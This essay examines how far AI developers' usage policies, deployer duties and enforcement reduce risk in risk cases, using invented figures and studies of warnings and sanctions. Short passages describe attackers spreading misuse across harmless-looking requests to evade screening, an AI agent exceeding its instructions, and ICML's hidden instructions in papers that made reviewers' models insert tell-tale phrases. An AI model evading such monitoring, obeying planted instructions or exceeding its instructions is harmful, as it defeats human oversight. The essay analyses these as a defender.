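# Usage policies and deployer obligations as mitigation in AI risk assessment

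## What a risk case is and where usage rules enter it

A risk case is a developer's documented argument, with evidence, that the risk from an AI model or system is acceptable. Developers prepare one before they release a capable model. The most structured form, the safety case, comes from older safety-critical industries. A typical risk case covers what the model can do, whom it might harm and which measures the developer has put in place. Those measures often include a usage policy, which lists the uses that are prohibited or allowed only under certain conditions. They may also include duties on deployers, the organisations that build products on the model or use it in their own work. These rules don't change the model itself, so they lower risk only if people follow them or if someone finds and stops those who don't.

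### Baseline risk, residual risk and credit

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a two-stage process that its members typically use. A developer first tests whether a model has capabilities that could enable severe harm, such as the ability to substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If it does, the developer applies mitigations, assesses how well they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

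Baseline risk is the expected harm before the developer counts a given mitigation, and residual risk is the expected harm that remains after counting it. Credit is the difference between the two, which is how much the mitigation lowers the risk estimate in the risk case.

How much credit a usage policy should get depends on which other mitigations the developer has already counted. In an invented example, a model would contribute to 100 harmful incidents a year, a filter stops 90% of them, and a usage policy would dissuade half of the people behind them. The policy would prevent 50 incidents on its own but only 5 after the filter, assuming that the two effects are independent. Adding the standalone figures would give 140 prevented incidents, more than the 100 that would have occurred. Even 5 may be too high, because the people the policy dissuades may be the same people the filter would have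 stopped.

Usage policies have an uncertain place in this scheme. The Forum sorts mitigations into five types: limits on what the model knows, training that shapes its responses, detection of harmful use, control of access, and help for outside defenders. It accepts that a mitigation can be administrative as well as technical. It places acceptable-use policies (another name for usage policies) under access control, where they guide decisions about which verified users may have a version with relaxed safeguards. This role is modest, and the Forum gives no method for estimating how much harm the policy prevents by itself.

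A medical example shows why the estimate is hard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requires in its *Usage Policy* that a qualified person with authority to change a diagnosis or treatment recommendation "meaningfully review" it before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. Suppose another developer has a similar clause, "a clinician must review the output". It expects 1,000 harmful medical errors a year across its deployers' products and has good evidence that a clinician who reads the output catches 90% of them, so it enters a residual risk of 100 errors a year.

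That figure is right only if every deployer obeys. If the deployers that obey account for 40% of the errors, review catches 360 and leaves 640, more than six times the number in the risk case. The developer had sound evidence about clinicians but none about deployers. Its argument contains a reliance, meaning that it depends on another party doing something the developer does not do itself. How much credit may the developer claim for catching those 900 errors, and what would it have to know first?

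### Which document does what

The answer depends partly on which document contains the rule. Developers publish several kinds of document about permitted use, which differ in whom they govern and what happens after a breach.

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the policies of 30 developers. A usage policy governs users' conduct, and developers make it legally binding by including it in their terms of service or in a copyright licence for the model. The platform terms are the contract under which a developer, cloud service or app store gives access to the model. Unlike a list of prohibitions, they name the parties, include a right to suspend service and set out a procedure for disputes. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024, since replaced) incorporated the usage policy by reference and allowed Anthropic to update it.

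Model cards, which developers publish alongside models to describe their intended and out-of-scope uses, have less legal force. Klyman notes that they are not enforceable contracts and that licences do not generally refer to them. For example, the software company Databricks warned in the model card for MPT-30B against human-facing use "without further guardrails and user consent". But it released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no restrictions on use, so a company that ignored the warning would not have breached the licence.

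Model behaviour policies govern the model rather than the user. A developer decides which requests the model should refuse, then trains it accordingly or adds a filter. These policies often share content with usage policies. For example, OpenAI reported that it had removed some material that violated its usage policies from GPT-4's training data and had trained the model to refuse certain requests. In such a case, the policy specifies what the model should refuse, and training produces the refusals. The refusals are therefore an effect of the technical safeguard, and a risk case that also credits them to the written rule counts them twice.

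Deployers also have legal duties that do not depend on their contract with the developer. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) gives the example of *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling on a full-price ticket. A tribunal held that the airline owed him a duty of care and was liable for negligent misrepresentation. Developers acknowledge that deployers have such separate duties. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the company's rules as "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations", and Anthropic tells users that its requirements do not replace local law.

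The baseline for judging a usage clause is what deployers would do without it. If the law already requires a hospital to have a licensed doctor decide on treatment, some of the review that a developer hopes for would happen anyway. A risk case should credit the clause only for the change it makes to deployers' behavior.

### From the developer to the user

The same model can reach the public by several routes, with increasing distance between the author of the usage rules and the person typing. Claude provides examples of four.

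The shortest route is Anthropic's own app, where the company that wrote the usage policy has a contract with the individual user. That contract, the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), includes the policy. Anthropic also has a record of the use, because it keeps the inputs and outputs of its consumer plans, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). When an employer buys the app for its staff, the employer becomes the customer and, under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, must tell the staff that the usage policy applies.

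Direct access through an application programming interface (API) lets a company send requests to the model from its own software. The company contracts with Anthropic, and under the 2024 commercial terms it had to follow the usage policy and cooperate with reasonable requests for information about its identity and use. Anthropic runs the model, but for some business customers it does not keep prompts and outputs, an arrangement called zero data retention. Safeguards then screen each request separately. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that this screening can miss an attacker who spreads an operation over many requests that each look harmless.

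Anthropic has changed its answer to this problem within six months. In June 2026 it began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, which it calls "covered models", on every platform that offers them. In November it launched a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets eligible customers keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated software scans the records for signs of attack. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that if the software finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot open the underlying data and the customer decides how to respond. The customer has a strong reason to investigate an intruder using a stolen account or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. The arrangement gives much weaker assurance when the customer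 itself is breaking the policy, because the customer controls the evidence. OpenAI may go further. Metz reports that it is testing a method that would hide prompts and responses from the company even during processing.

When a customer uses a model through a cloud platform, another company runs the model. Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Google's Vertex AI both offer Claude this way. The customer must comply with both Anthropic's terms and its agreement with the cloud provider. An older set of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock was already a direct agreement between Anthropic and the customer. Despite having terms with these customers, Anthropic by default has no access to what they enter or receive on either platform.

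AWS has that access, within limits. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may use automated tools to find breaches of its own rules or the model developer's, and it may suspend customers who do not comply. This wording allows AWS to act but does not commit it to doing so at any particular frequency. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of the covered models, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the automated tools flag. Customers eligible for Anthropic's new scheme are exempt from retention until 31 December 2026. AWS does not pass the retained material to Anthropic, although Anthropic's terms give Anthropic a right to review data from covered models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers make human review by Amazon a condition of access to their models. A developer that counts such review in its risk case relies on Amazon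 to carry it out.

A deployer's product adds one more party. Suppose a software firm builds a symptom checker on Claude and sells it to clinics. The patient deals with the clinic, the clinic with the software firm, and the software firm with Anthropic, perhaps through AWS. Anthropic's usage policy covers "the end users of products or services integrating Claude", but a patient who opens the symptom checker may never have agreed to anything with Anthropic. The link between them is a flow-down clause, a contract term that requires a deployer to impose the developer's rules on its own customers. The 2024 version called for "reasonable efforts" to ensure that users complied, so a deployer could meet that standard even if some users broke the rules.

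The deployer can also see who the users are, what they see on screen and what happens to the answer. The developer or cloud provider sees at most the text of the requests, and may not know that the product exists. OpenAI required companies to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations. Since November 2026 it has required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for applications, such as the symptom checker, that only use a model to power their features.

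Claude's weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, are not available for download, so the fifth route needs another example. Meta released Llama 2 with open weights and a usage policy inside the licence. Anyone who downloads the weights accepts that licence and can then run the model on their own machines, where Meta has few means of observing them. The licence's legal force is also doubtful, because, as Klyman points out, it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights at all. He also cites an argument that under Responsible AI Licenses, a family of open licences with use restrictions, the first recipient has no duty to enforce the restrictions against the next, and the developer cannot sue the next recipient. Of the 30 developers in his study, 12 had openly released the weights of their flagship models.

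### Three meanings of "non-binding"

Critics often call usage rules non-binding, which can refer to any of three defects. A rule may be only advice that nobody has a duty to follow, like the warning in the MPT-30B model card. It may be a contract that the developer or cloud provider could enforce, by finding breaches and acting on them, but does not. Or it may be a contract that nobody could enforce, because no one has a legal claim against the person who breaks it or no one can learn of the breach. The rules for Llama 2 come close to this when the model runs on a private computer.

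The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can turn advice into a duty by putting it in the contract. It can address a lack of enforcement by adding staff, monitoring use and being willing to lose customers. Klyman found in 2024 that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies, and he saw little evidence that cloud platforms had built tools to apply each developer's separate rules. Neither remedy helps when the developer cannot see how the model is used and has no claim against the user. The developer then needs a different way to release the model to the public, or a safeguard that does not depend on the user's agreement.

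Some people may still follow a rule that has any of the three defects. Klyman expects private companies to comply even with the policies of open-weight models, because they fear legal risk, but thinks the average individual is much less likely to change behaviour. These expectations are reasonable, though they are not measurements. They suggest that a clause aimed at hospitals should get a different compliance estimate from one aimed at anonymous users.

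The clinician clause is a contractual duty, but it is less clear whether a developer could enforce it. Logs of prompts and outputs may be enough to reveal a request for malware, but even complete logs will not normally show whether a doctor read a recommendation before the patient did, because that step takes place inside the clinic. To find out how many of its deployers comply, a developer would have to ask them for evidence of the reviews, and the 2024 terms gave Anthropic a right to make reasonable requests of that sort. If a developer never uses such a right, it leaves an enforceable clause unenforced, and the 40% in the example remains a guess.

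## How a written rule can reduce harm, and by how much

A usage policy can reduce harm in four ways, and they work on different people.

### Four routes from rule to outcome

A written rule can reduce harm by alerting careless actors, who do not want to cause harm but have not thought about the risk. Some companies, for example, would gladly have a clinician check a medical tool's output if they learned from a rule that the developer thought it unsafe to skip the check. This information will not change the behavior of someone who already knows that the conduct is harmful, or of someone who never sees the rule.

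A rule can deter opportunistic actors, such as a marketing firm tempted to generate fake product reviews. If the reviews would earn the firm $1,000 and losing its account would cost it $10,000, the threat of suspension works only if the firm thinks its chance of getting caught is above 10%. Deterrence therefore depends on what customers believe about detection. A developer that catches many violators but never mentions it deters less misuse than it could.

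A rule can keep some customers out. A company whose business the policy prohibits may decline to sign, or the developer may ask applicants what they plan to do and turn some away. Asking works on organisations that answer honestly, but a determined fraudster will lie. A company kept out this way may take the same project to another developer, which reduces the risk from the first model but leaves the public no safer.

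Finally, a rule can authorise the developer to cut off a violator's access, which the violator might otherwise call a breach of contract. This can work even if the violator hasn't read the rule or doesn't care about it, so it is the most useful route against determined actors. But the developer acts only after a violation, when some of the harm may already have happened, and the violator can often open another account.

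### Putting the routes together

A simple formula combines the four routes. It is an illustration and not an established model, and all the inputs used with it here are invented:

reduction = c × [b + (1 − b) × d × s × (1 − e)]

The reduction is the fraction of baseline harm that the rule prevents. Here c is the share of actors the rule reaches, and b is the share of those actors who comply only because of the rule, whether it informed them, deterred them or turned them away. People who would have behaved well anyway do not count towards b, because they cause none of the baseline harm.

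The remaining share of actors, 1 − b, break the rule. The developer or deployer finds a share d of their violations (the detection rate). By the time it acts, only a share s of the harm is still preventable, and a share e of the people it sanctions return and continue. Enforcement therefore prevents d × s × (1 − e) of the harm that the violators would have caused.

| | Determined fraudster | Careless deployer |
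|---|---|---|
| Reached by the rule (c) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Comply because of the rule alone (b) | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Detection rate (d) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Harm still preventable (s) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Return after a sanction (e) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reduction in harm | 14.5% | about 45% |
| Reduction without enforcement | 5% | 36% |

Among the fraudsters, a few comply, which removes 5% of the harm. Enforcement prevents a tenth of the remaining 95% (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5), or another 9.5 percentage points. The careless deployers are harder to detect, because a skipped review leaves little trace in the developer's logs, but a legitimate company usually corrects its practice once someone complains.

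Suppose each of the two groups would cause 50 harmful incidents without the rule. About 80 of the 100 incidents would remain with the rule alone, and about 70 with the rule and its enforcement. A risk case based on full compliance would put the number at zero.

Because the enforcement terms multiply, one low term limits the effect of raising the others. Even if the developer detected every fraudulent use, the reduction for fraudsters would rise only to about 29%, since half of the harm would already have happened and half of the fraudsters would return. Faster action or better identity checks might reduce harm more than further work on detection.

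The figures without enforcement also overstate how much harm the rule prevents. They hold b fixed, but b depends on d, because deployers who expect no detection have no sanction to fear. If half of the compliant deployers comply only because they expect the developer to check, b falls to 0.2 when enforcement stops. The rule then prevents 18% of the deployers' harm instead of 36%, and between 88 and 89 of the 100 incidents remain.

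The available experiments can suggest a realistic value of b only by analogy, because they tested other rules and warnings rather than AI usage policies.

### Whether people know the rule

Few consumers read the terms they accept. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

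Making the licence easier to find may not help much. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who did read it were equally likely to buy the product whatever the licence said. This weakens the idea that terms keep customers out, although buyers might pay more attention to a clause that forbids what they plan to do.

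These studies are more than a decade old and describe people shopping for software. A hospital with a legal department is much more likely to read its contract. But if only two consumers in 1,000 open the terms, the terms alone can inform at most 0.2% of them about the policy. Others may learn the rule from a refusal by the model, from an employer or from the news. The developer can still suspend an account under terms the user hasn't read, so c should count everyone the contract covers, and b should account for people not reading it.

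A developer or deployer can reach users who don't read the written rules by putting a message in the product itself. In *Safety Nudges*, one of several tests of this on AI chatbots published in 2026, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues built a browser extension in which a second AI model checks each exchange for 14 kinds of problem, including reliance on the chatbot for medical or legal judgment, and shows a warning below the reply if it finds one. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all reported greater awareness of possible harms. The researchers found that this did not necessarily lead to a discernible change in behaviour, though a study this small could miss a modest effect.

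*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result from a much larger trial. It recruited 2,800 people, and those who had been in a dispute with someone discussed it with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label above the chat. The others saw a statement that the chatbot was not human, a warning about sycophancy (its tendency to flatter and agree), or that warning with a description of the harm sycophancy can do. The labels changed what participants thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on how right they felt or whether they intended to repair the relationship.

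*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a better result. Participants talked to a language model that tried to shift their attitudes or beliefs, and those who first saw a general warning were somewhat protected. One possible explanation for the difference is that people may be more willing to resist a chatbot they know is arguing with them than one that flatters them.

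In all three studies, the people warned about the model's faults were also the people at risk. The studies are therefore relevant to rules that require deployers to tell users that they are talking to an AI or that they should check its answers. To count such a rule as a mitigation, a developer needs evidence that users act differently, because surveys could show high awareness while the harm stays the same. The studies provide little evidence about users who intend to misuse a model.

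### Rules that ask people to stop

The best-known field experiment on posted rules took place on r/science, a Reddit discussion forum with more than 13 million subscribers at the time. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms*, Matias (2019) tested whether displaying the forum's rules would reduce unruly behaviour. For 29 days in 2016, a notice with the rules appeared at the top of some discussions but not others, and the moderators who judged the comments did not know which discussions had it. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers.

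Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules. The notice raised that chance by about 8 percentage points, so it prevented roughly 18% of violations in a fixed number of comments. That figure is one rough estimate of b.

In *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (2016), Matias reports that newcomers' comments rose by 70% on average with the notice, and that the total number of comments removed may have risen as well. As a rough estimate, about 48 of every 100 newcomer comments would break the rules without the notice. With it, there would be 170 comments, of which about 66 would break the rules, so the number of violations would rise by about 40% even though the rate fell.

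The same could happen with an AI model. A clear usage policy might reassure cautious hospitals, which would then build more medical products on the model. Each product would be safer than before, but total harm could still grow. The formula does not capture this because it assumes the policy does not change the amount of use. Matias also could not tell whether individuals had changed their behaviour or different people had chosen to comment.

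The notice stated a norm and threatened to enforce it. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* quotes its warning to newcomers that "comments will be removed" for various offences and its mention of the forum's 1,200 moderators. The threat was credible, since moderators had removed about half of newcomers' comments in the previous month. Few AI services could plausibly claim to catch violations at that rate, so an estimate of b from r/science is probably too high for them.

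Messages without a threat may have less effect. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people using a simulated social media feed. The messages appealed to social norms, empathy, reputation and similar considerations, and none significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content.

Researchers have also tested rules about using AI. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked 720 people who do small online tasks for pay to summarise medical abstracts. They randomly varied whether workers were asked not to use a language model, and whether the page made using one harder by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. They then used a classifier to estimate how many summaries came from a model.

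With no request and no obstacle, the classifier's estimate was 27.6%. A direct request alone lowered it to 24.0%, and combining the request with either obstacle lowered it to about 16%. Averaged over the page designs, the direct request lowered the estimate from about 24% to about 19%. These figures imply that b is between 13% and 24%, close to the rough figure from r/science. A vaguer request, to summarise the abstract "in your own words", had no significant effect.

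In the workers' own reports, by contrast, the share who admitted using a model when there was no obstacle fell from 15.8% without a request to 3.0% with a direct one. Each group had only about 80 people, but the request seems to have reduced admitted use more than actual use. A developer that asks its deployers whether they follow the clinician clause could get the same false reassurance.

These workers had little to lose and were avoiding a tedious task, so their behaviour is a better guide to careless deployers than to fraudsters. Evidence from academic publishing gives little reason to expect better compliance from professionals with reputations to protect. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI, and AI-assisted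 writing grew about as fast in those journals as in the rest.

Most of the policies allow AI assistance as long as authors disclose it, so disclosure is a better test of compliance than that growth. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI for writing. They estimated that in the first quarter of 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Some of those papers appeared in journals without a policy, and others may predate their journal's policy, since He and Bu did not know when each policy took effect. The gap is too wide for either explanation to account for much of it, which means that hardly any authors followed the disclosure rule even though it was easy to follow.

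### Warnings to people who intend harm

Computer intruders are closer to the determined fraudster. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up computers solely for people to break into. Once an intruder got in, some of the machines displayed a banner warning that unauthorised use could lead to criminal penalties and that the system was recording what users did. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768.

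The banner shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce how often they came back. According to START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, Maimon argued that a hacker who stays five minutes can do much less damage than one who stays ten. That is plausible, but Maimon and colleagues measured time, not damage.

Later trials also found little effect. Wilson and colleagues (2015) compared 660 computers, some with a surveillance banner and some without, and intruders broke into computers in both groups about 4.5 times each. START reports that intruders who stayed longer than 50 seconds were 8% less likely to enter any commands if they had seen the banner. But CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's service for reviewing crime prevention programmes, found no significant difference in commands across all first intrusions. It also reviewed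 a 2017 trial by Testa and colleagues, in which the banner had no significant effect on whether intruders explored the system or changed file permissions. CrimeSolutions rates the banners "Ineffective" overall, with a small effect on the length of intrusions.

Unlike an intruder, an AI customer has an account to lose and perhaps a payment record that identifies him, so a warning could deter him more. Even so, these trials don't justify setting b for determined actors much above the 0.05 in the example.

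A warning may also make the remaining violations harder to find. Maimon and his colleagues drew on the theory of restrictive deterrence, which CrimeSolutions describes as the idea that some offenders respond to a threat by changing their methods to avoid detection instead of giving up crime. On an AI service, a fraudster who learns about monitoring might spread his requests over several accounts. The warning would then raise b a little among opportunistic users and lower d among determined ones.

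Research on people who search for child sexual abuse material shows that the effect of a warning depends heavily on whether its threat is credible. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments that used decoy websites on the ordinary web. Visitors who saw a legal warning, particularly one that mentioned the police or the tracing of their internet address, left at significantly higher rates than visitors who saw none. Such a threat is less credible on Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses.

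Ó Ciardha and colleagues ran an experiment on Ahmia, a Tor search engine that blocks searches for child sexual abuse material and displays a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. Over 140 days, more than 3 million searches triggered a warning. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the old warning with nine new ones, and the share of warnings that led to a click on the help resources rose from 8.73% to 15.67%. All eight persuasive messages did better than a neutral one, and a message about the harm to children did best.

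The experiment suggests that a warning's wording matters and that an offer of help can influence some people whom a threat would not. However, more than four in five warnings led to no click on a help link, and a click does not show that an offence was prevented. AI developers could apply this finding to a model's refusal messages, but the effect would come from the message on the screen, not from the clause in the terms.

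### What sanctions add

The trials so far mostly concern how people behave before anyone has punished them. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) uses 412 million Facebook comments to study what people do afterwards. Facebook's software scores comments for violence and incitement. It hides those above one threshold, and above a higher one it deletes the comment and warns the commenter. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so comparing what the commenters do next approximates a randomised trial.

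First-time offenders whose comments fell just short of deletion had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Deletion reduced that by 0.12, or about half, and the effect lasted for at least four weeks. In discussions with 20 or fewer comments, other participants also broke the rules less after a deletion, which supports the view that visible enforcement raises voluntary compliance. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on later behaviour.

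This is the most encouraging of these results for AI services because it suggests that many people change their conduct after a sanction and that e can be well below 1. But it applies to borderline cases and to people who wanted to keep using Facebook. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also counted only the violations that Facebook acted on, so a user who learned to evade the software would look the same as one who had reformed.

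The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) provides a recent example of the whole sequence, from agreement to sanction. Some reviewers were forbidden to use language models at all, and each of them had agreed to this rule in advance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) explains how the organisers checked compliance. They hid instructions in each submitted paper that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review, then had a person verify every match.

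The organisers caught 506 reviewers who had written 795 reviews that broke the conference's ban, about 1% of all reviews. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers. They acted only against people who had accepted the ban, so the written rule gave them grounds for the sanction even where it had not prevented the violation.

The true number of violations was probably higher than the number the trap caught, because the trap was easy to avoid and was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues accept that it may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave the paper to a model and pasted its answer into the form. The 1% is a share of all reviews, including those by people whom the conference allowed to use language models for some purposes.

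A fraudster on an AI service has more reason than a reviewer to learn how detection works, so the detection rate of 0.4 in the example may be far too high. At a rate of 0.1, the reduction in harm from fraudsters falls from 14.5% to about 7%, and 5 percentage points of that reduction come from the few fraudsters assumed to comply without enforcement.

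## What the policies say, whom they bind and whether they travel with the model

A usage policy can lower risk only among the people it reaches, which depends on what it says, whom it binds, and whether it still applies when others copy and adapt the model.

### How much policies differ

In a 2024 study, Klyman read 30 developers' policies line by line and listed every distinct use that they prohibited, which gave him 127 restrictions. He then recorded which policies named each restriction in nearly the same words. This method measures explicit wording, so a policy that never mentions fraud scores zero for fraud even if it bans all illegal activity. All 30 policies had a general ban of that kind.

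Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the 127 restrictions, and OpenAI's and Cohere's contained 46 each. The policy of the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the open-weight model Falcon 180B, contained 6. On average, developers that released their flagship weights openly had slightly longer lists than those that did not (24.5 restrictions versus 20). One of Klyman's explanations is that an open developer often cannot enforce its policy against individual users, so another prohibition adds little to its burden. If he is right, the length of a list is a poor guide to how much harm the policy prevents.

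Explicit restrictions on misinformation and harassment were the most common, each appearing in 26 policies. Fewer policies named harm to children (21), medical advice (8) or weapons (7). Klyman suggests that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. The counts are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the general bans on illegal activity already covered child sexual abuse material, but much misinformation is legal, so those bans would not cover it.

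These differences cause trouble for companies that host models from several developers. Klyman measured the agreement between two policies as the share of the 127 restrictions that both named or both omitted. AWS distributed models from Anthropic and six other developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six developers' policies on less than 60% of the restrictions. AWS would therefore have had to enforce several substantially different sets of rules.

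*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five companies banned illegal activity, incitement to violence and harm to children. Only Anthropic and OpenAI specifically banned developing weapons, and only Anthropic specifically banned attacking critical infrastructure.

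### Bans, conditions and exceptions

Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their policies since then. Anthropic announced its current policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. OpenAI's took effect on 20 November. Each policy bans some uses outright, allows others under certain conditions, and permits exceptions.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Banned, including software that makes weapons work | Banned |
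| Personal medical or legal advice | A qualified person reviews it first, and the recipient learns that AI produced it | A licensed professional has "appropriate involvement" |
| Decisions on jobs, credit or housing | A qualified person reviews them first, and the individual learns that AI was involved | A human reviews them |
| Machinery that could injure someone | A qualified person can stop it, and independent limits apply | No separate rule, but human review of high-stakes actions in areas such as critical infrastructure |
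| Political campaigning | Banned if deceptive | Banned |
| Law enforcement | Decisions about suspects and offenders banned | Requires OpenAI's approval |

Many outright bans are hard to enforce by training the model to refuse, because they depend on facts the model has no access to. For example, Anthropic prohibits looking for vulnerabilities in a computer system without the owner's authorisation but allows it with authorisation. Two people could therefore send identical requests, one of which is allowed and the other a violation. Filtering out both would stop legitimate security work, while letting both through would rely on users to comply with the ban.

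Other bans rely mainly on a technical safeguard. The new rule that attracted the most press attention prohibits "sustained and needless" cruelty towards Claude. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) points out that Claude could already end persistently abusive conversations. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026), this will remain the main way of enforcing the rule. The safeguard works even on users who have never heard of the rule, so a developer should attribute its effect to the model's behaviour and not to the policy.

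Conditional uses require more of deployers. Anthropic attaches conditions to recommendations about individuals in 11 areas, including medicine, law, credit, insurance and employment. The output must be reviewed by someone with the training or experience to evaluate it in that field, plus a licence where the law requires one, and the reviewer remains responsible for the result. OpenAI's rule on professional advice is looser, because it does not define what involvement is "appropriate". A doctor who approved the design of a symptom checker but never saw its answers to patients might satisfy OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's, which requires review before the advice reaches the patient. Evidence that clinicians catch 90% of errors when they read each output could therefore support credit for Anthropic's clause but not for OpenAI's.

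Anthropic's conditions for machinery require that a qualified person be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, which works only if that person is paying attention. They also require that a controller independent of the model enforce limits on quantities such as speed, force and temperature, which keep working when nobody is watching. These limits are a technical safeguard that the developer could ask to see tested, although it still relies on the deployer to install them.

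Meta's policy for Llama 2 was blunter. It banned uses that risk bodily harm, including the operation of "heavy machinery", which it did not define. Klyman notes that a robotics company could plausibly have breached this ban just by using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Such a ban doesn't tell a company that goes ahead anyway how to operate safely, whereas Anthropic's conditions at least specify what to install.

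The conditions also have limits that are easy to overlook when writing a risk case. Anthropic's do not apply to general health information or wellness content, and they let an insurer pay a claim without human review if the decision is wholly favourable to the customer. In the clinician example, some of the 1,000 medical errors might come from general information that patients then apply to themselves. The review clause would not prevent those errors even if every deployer obeyed it.

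A condition's scope can change with each revision. Anthropic's *usage policy update* for September 2025 limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see. The 2026 text covers anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, including an employer with an internal hiring tool. But Search Engine Journal noticed that its list of 11 areas omits automatically published journalism, which was on the 2025 list. Anthropic says its requirements for high-risk recommendations have not changed and that it rewrote the section to specify what they cover. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) likewise describes its changes to the rules on high-stakes uses as clarifications. Even so, a developer that measured compliance under an old text should check that the new one covers the same uses before reusing the figure.

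Developers also promote some of the uses they place conditions on. Davidson and colleagues describe how Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026 and suggested patient care coordination as one of its uses. That is consistent with Anthropic's policy if customers carry out the required reviews. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in the same month, when its service terms still described its services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". OpenAI also reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Estimating medical use from the service terms alone would badly underestimate it, so a risk case should use the developer's own figures.

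Some customers operate under different rules. Security and life-science researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programmes. Anthropic may also agree tailored restrictions with government customers if it judges the remaining protections adequate. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners after considering the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Each exception covers only the approved partner and use. OpenAI requires such approval for national security work, which it once banned more broadly. Klyman cites a report that in January 2024 the company deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses.

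The public text does not show how many customers have exceptions or what they agreed to. The developer cannot count a ban as a mitigation for customers exempt from it, and should assess their use separately, under the conditions in their contracts.

### What makes a term enforceable

To enforce a usage rule in court, a developer has to show that the other side agreed to it. The developer needs a claim against whoever broke the rule and a useful remedy that the court can order. If the rule is part of a licence, the developer must also hold a legal right in what it licenses.

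Consumer terms usually treat use as agreement. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) state that people accept them by using the services, and Anthropic has a similar provision. Whether such terms bind users depends on how clearly the company presents them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, explain that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless users had actual notice or a reasonable person would have noticed them. In *Nguyen v Barnes & Noble* (2014), for instance, an appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that the retailer had only linked to from its web pages. A developer has a much stronger case if users must tick a box to accept the terms.

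The developer must also have a claim against the right person. A patient who uses a symptom checker may have no contract with Anthropic, so the deployer is easier to hold responsible. Marks & Clerk warn that a company with a customer-facing chatbot may be exposed to its users' behaviour, and advise such companies to check whether their terms deal with it. Someone harmed by a breach is usually in a weaker position than the developer. If a clinic skips the required review, an injured patient may be able to sue the clinic for negligence, but generally cannot enforce the contract between the clinic and Anthropic.

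The developer may have little to claim even after a clear breach. Contract damages normally compensate the party that sues for its own loss, and when a clinic skips a review, the patient bears most of the loss. The developer's practical remedy is therefore to suspend the account, which it can do without going to court, but only while it or a cooperating host controls access.

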